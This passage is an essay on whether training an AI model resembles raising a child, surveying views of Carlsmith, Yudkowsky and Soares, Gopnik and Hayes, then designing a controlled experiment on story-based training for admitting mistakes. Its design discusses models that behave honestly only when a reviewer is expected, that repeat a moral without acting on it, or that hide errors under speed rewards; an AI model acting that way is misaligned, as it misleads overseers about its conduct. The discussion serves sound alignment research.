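Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and helped to write Claude's constitution, defends a narrower version of the comparison. In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking only for himself, he described such a constitution as more a guide to raising the model than a law for it to follow. Someone whose mother raised them to be honest doesn't usually ask what she would want before telling the truth, and wouldn't start lying if she changed her mind. Carlsmith worries that a model whose only value is loyalty to a document might do something terrible if somebody rewrote the document to demand it.

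His argument doesn't require Claude to have had anything like a childhood. A model's idea of a character comes from human writing, so it probably draws heavily on human psychology. Training Claude is then more like inventing a detailed fictional character and teaching a network to predict what that character would do. Carlsmith warns that a model may pick up human traits it doesn't need, such as a fear of death. He also warns that the evidence behind these training choices is far less rigorous than the stakes require.

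*Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, makes the case against applying findings about children to AI. It argues that kindness and lectures work on children because a complicated set of inborn drives determines how they respond, and an AI has a completely different origin. It also argues that upbringing has limits even in humans, since the Soviet Union failed to educate people into perfect selflessness. Finally, it argues that an AI can imitate a trait without having it, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person isn't drunk.

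The point about inborn drives is strong, and the honesty experiments give it some support. If the Washington story works by reassuring a child who is afraid of getting into trouble, it depends on a fear that a model may not have. The Soviet example is much weaker, because it shows inborn motives resisting education, and a model without those motives might be easier to shape. The point about imitation is partly right, since models playing historical figures often backed down when challenged. But if Claude is handling somebody's email, its behaviour matters more than whether it truly holds a value, at least until a situation arises in which it stops imitating that value.

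Developmental psychologists don't all support the comparison. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik recommends that people working on alignment learn from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers, who face a similar problem with every new generation. In an interview, *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, she called caregiving a potentially powerful metaphor but said nobody is close to raising AIs as if they were humans. She has since discussed AI as a "cultural technology" rather than an intelligence, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025. On that view, a model is more like a library than a pupil, and adding 12,000 good stories changes the library's collection.

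The psychologist Steven Hayes is more sympathetic. In *Moral Education of AI* (2026), he asks whether making AI moral takes the same work as raising moral people, who need to know the rules but also be able to face difficulty and see other points of view. Anthropic's stories about psychological health have a similar aim. Hayes's essay helps in deciding what a good character would be like, but it doesn't show that a model could acquire one the way a child does.

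Some writers also use the comparison to say what people owe to AI. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends a style of parenting that supports autonomy, and proposes that people negotiate constitutions with AI instead of dictating them. But training shapes the preferences the model would bring to the negotiation, as the stories about spreadsheets did, so a developer could train a model to want whatever it planned to offer the model.

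People who accept the comparison between training a model and raising a child disagree about who the parents are. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* (2026), a critique of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, gives that role mainly to the engineers who train a model and the companies that deploy it, and treats users as the community around it. That seems right for stories, because nothing a user says to a chatbot changes the model's weights unless the developer later trains on the conversation.

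The comparison with upbringing is therefore more useful for choosing what to teach a model than for predicting how it will learn. Experiments with children have a more practical use as a source of controls that most story experiments on models have lacked.

### Testing a set of stories properly

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit its mistakes. Researchers make 32 copies of the model and randomly assign eight to each of four sets of texts.

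| Texts | What happens in them | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Target stories | An assistant in a warehouse finds that it has miscounted the stock, tells the manager and is thanked | Whether these stories help |
| Neutral stories | The same assistant counts the stock and nothing goes wrong | Whether any story about an assistant would do |
| Plain exposition | Articles about warehouse work explain why it is right to admit mistakes | Whether the lesson needs a story |
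| Punished wrongdoing | The assistant hides its mistake, and the manager finds out and replaces it | Whether a cautionary tale works as well |

All four sets need the same number of texts, of equal length. The articles should state the lesson only about as often as the target stories convey it, with ordinary facts about warehouses in between. Otherwise the articles would contain far more guidance per page than the stories, a difference that may explain why Tice and colleagues' short documents did better than long stories. Every copy then gets the same training on conversations. Nobody tells any copy to be like the assistant in the warehouse, because a similar request made the cherry tree experiment harder to interpret.

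Using several copies matters more than running a huge number of tests. Two copies can turn out differently even if they train on the same texts, for instance because they see them in a different order, and testing one copy 10,000 times can't reveal that. Let *p* be the share of tests in which copies hide a mistake, *s* the standard deviation between copies with the same training, *m* the number of tests per copy and *k* the number of copies in each group. The smallest difference the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

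3 × √(2(*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) / *k*).

If *p* is 0.30, *s* is 0.05 (a guess), *m* is 1,000 and *k* is 8, this comes to about 8 percentage points. Running ten times as many tests per copy would barely lower it, while doubling the number of copies would lower it to about 5.5 points.

Training 32 models from scratch would take about 640,000 hours on a high-end chip, based on the roughly 20,000 hours that each of Tice and colleagues' models took. Adding the texts in a short final stage, as they also did, needs less than a five-hundredth as much text per copy. The researchers should also check general ability, because Tice and colleagues' texts about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

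The next tests measure behaviour by giving the model control of files, messages or payments and requiring it to act. In the near test, it is counting stock in a different warehouse and discovers its own earlier error. In the middle test, it has told a user that a program works and then finds a bug it introduced. In the far test, it is handling payments for a shop and notices that a customer has paid twice, which nobody else knows. The model hasn't made a mistake in the far test, so it has to generalise from admitting mistakes to being honest in general.

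Half the tests could say that someone will review the records, and half could say that nobody will. The reviewer is the nearest equivalent to the adult who waits for a child's answer. The people or programs scoring the results shouldn't know which texts each copy of the model has seen. Researchers should also ask each copy what it thinks about admitting mistakes, and report those answers separately. If these answers improve but behaviour in the tests doesn't, the model has learned to repeat the moral without acting on it.

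| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Target stories and exposition both beat neutral stories by the same amount | The lesson matters and the story form adds nothing |
| Target stories beat exposition as well | Something about a narrative helps, perhaps the character's thoughts |
| Target stories help, and punished wrongdoing makes the model worse than neutral stories do | The model copies what characters do, whatever happens to them |
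| Target stories and punished wrongdoing help equally | Raising the subject is enough, or the model learns from the punishment too |
| All four groups improve equally on the original model | The extra text or the conversations helped, and the lesson didn't |
| Target stories help only when someone will review the records | The model has learned to behave well when it expects a check |

A fifth set of stories, in which the assistant hides its mistake and gets away with it, would help explain the fourth result. If those stories also improved behaviour, the better explanation would be that the stories work by raising the subject.

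How far the benefit extends beyond the training stories matters as much as its average size. If the stories helped only in warehouses, developers would have to write stories about every danger they can think of, and the dangers they can't think of would remain. A benefit in all three tests would be much better evidence that the model had learned something about honesty. If the stories helped with the double payment but not with the stock, the researchers should probably suspect a problem with their tests. Results on tests that resemble the training can also be a poor guide to results on tests that don't. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on four different ethical outlooks, and the ranking changed when the training covered only one kind of harm and the tests covered many.

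Finally, the researchers would train every copy further and repeat all three tests. Half the copies in each group would train on ordinary conversations, and the other half would be rewarded for finishing tasks quickly, which can encourage hiding errors. With only four copies in each half, this part could detect only large differences. If the benefit lasted through the conversations but not the rewards, the stories would be useful only while later training didn't work against them. A benefit that lasted through both would be the experiment's strongest result.

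If the gap disappears, researchers should check which group changed. The copies trained on target stories may have become less honest, which would mean that the stories' effect didn't last. Or the neutral group may have become just as honest, which would mean that later training taught the same thing and made the stories unnecessary.

Psychologists could test whether children and models respond for the same reasons by reading children short versions of the same four texts, with a child who spills paint in place of an assistant who miscounts stock. If cautionary tales improved children's behaviour but worsened models', a shared mechanism would be very unlikely. To detect an effect as large as the one reported for the Washington story, the study would need about 456 children who had done something they could confess.
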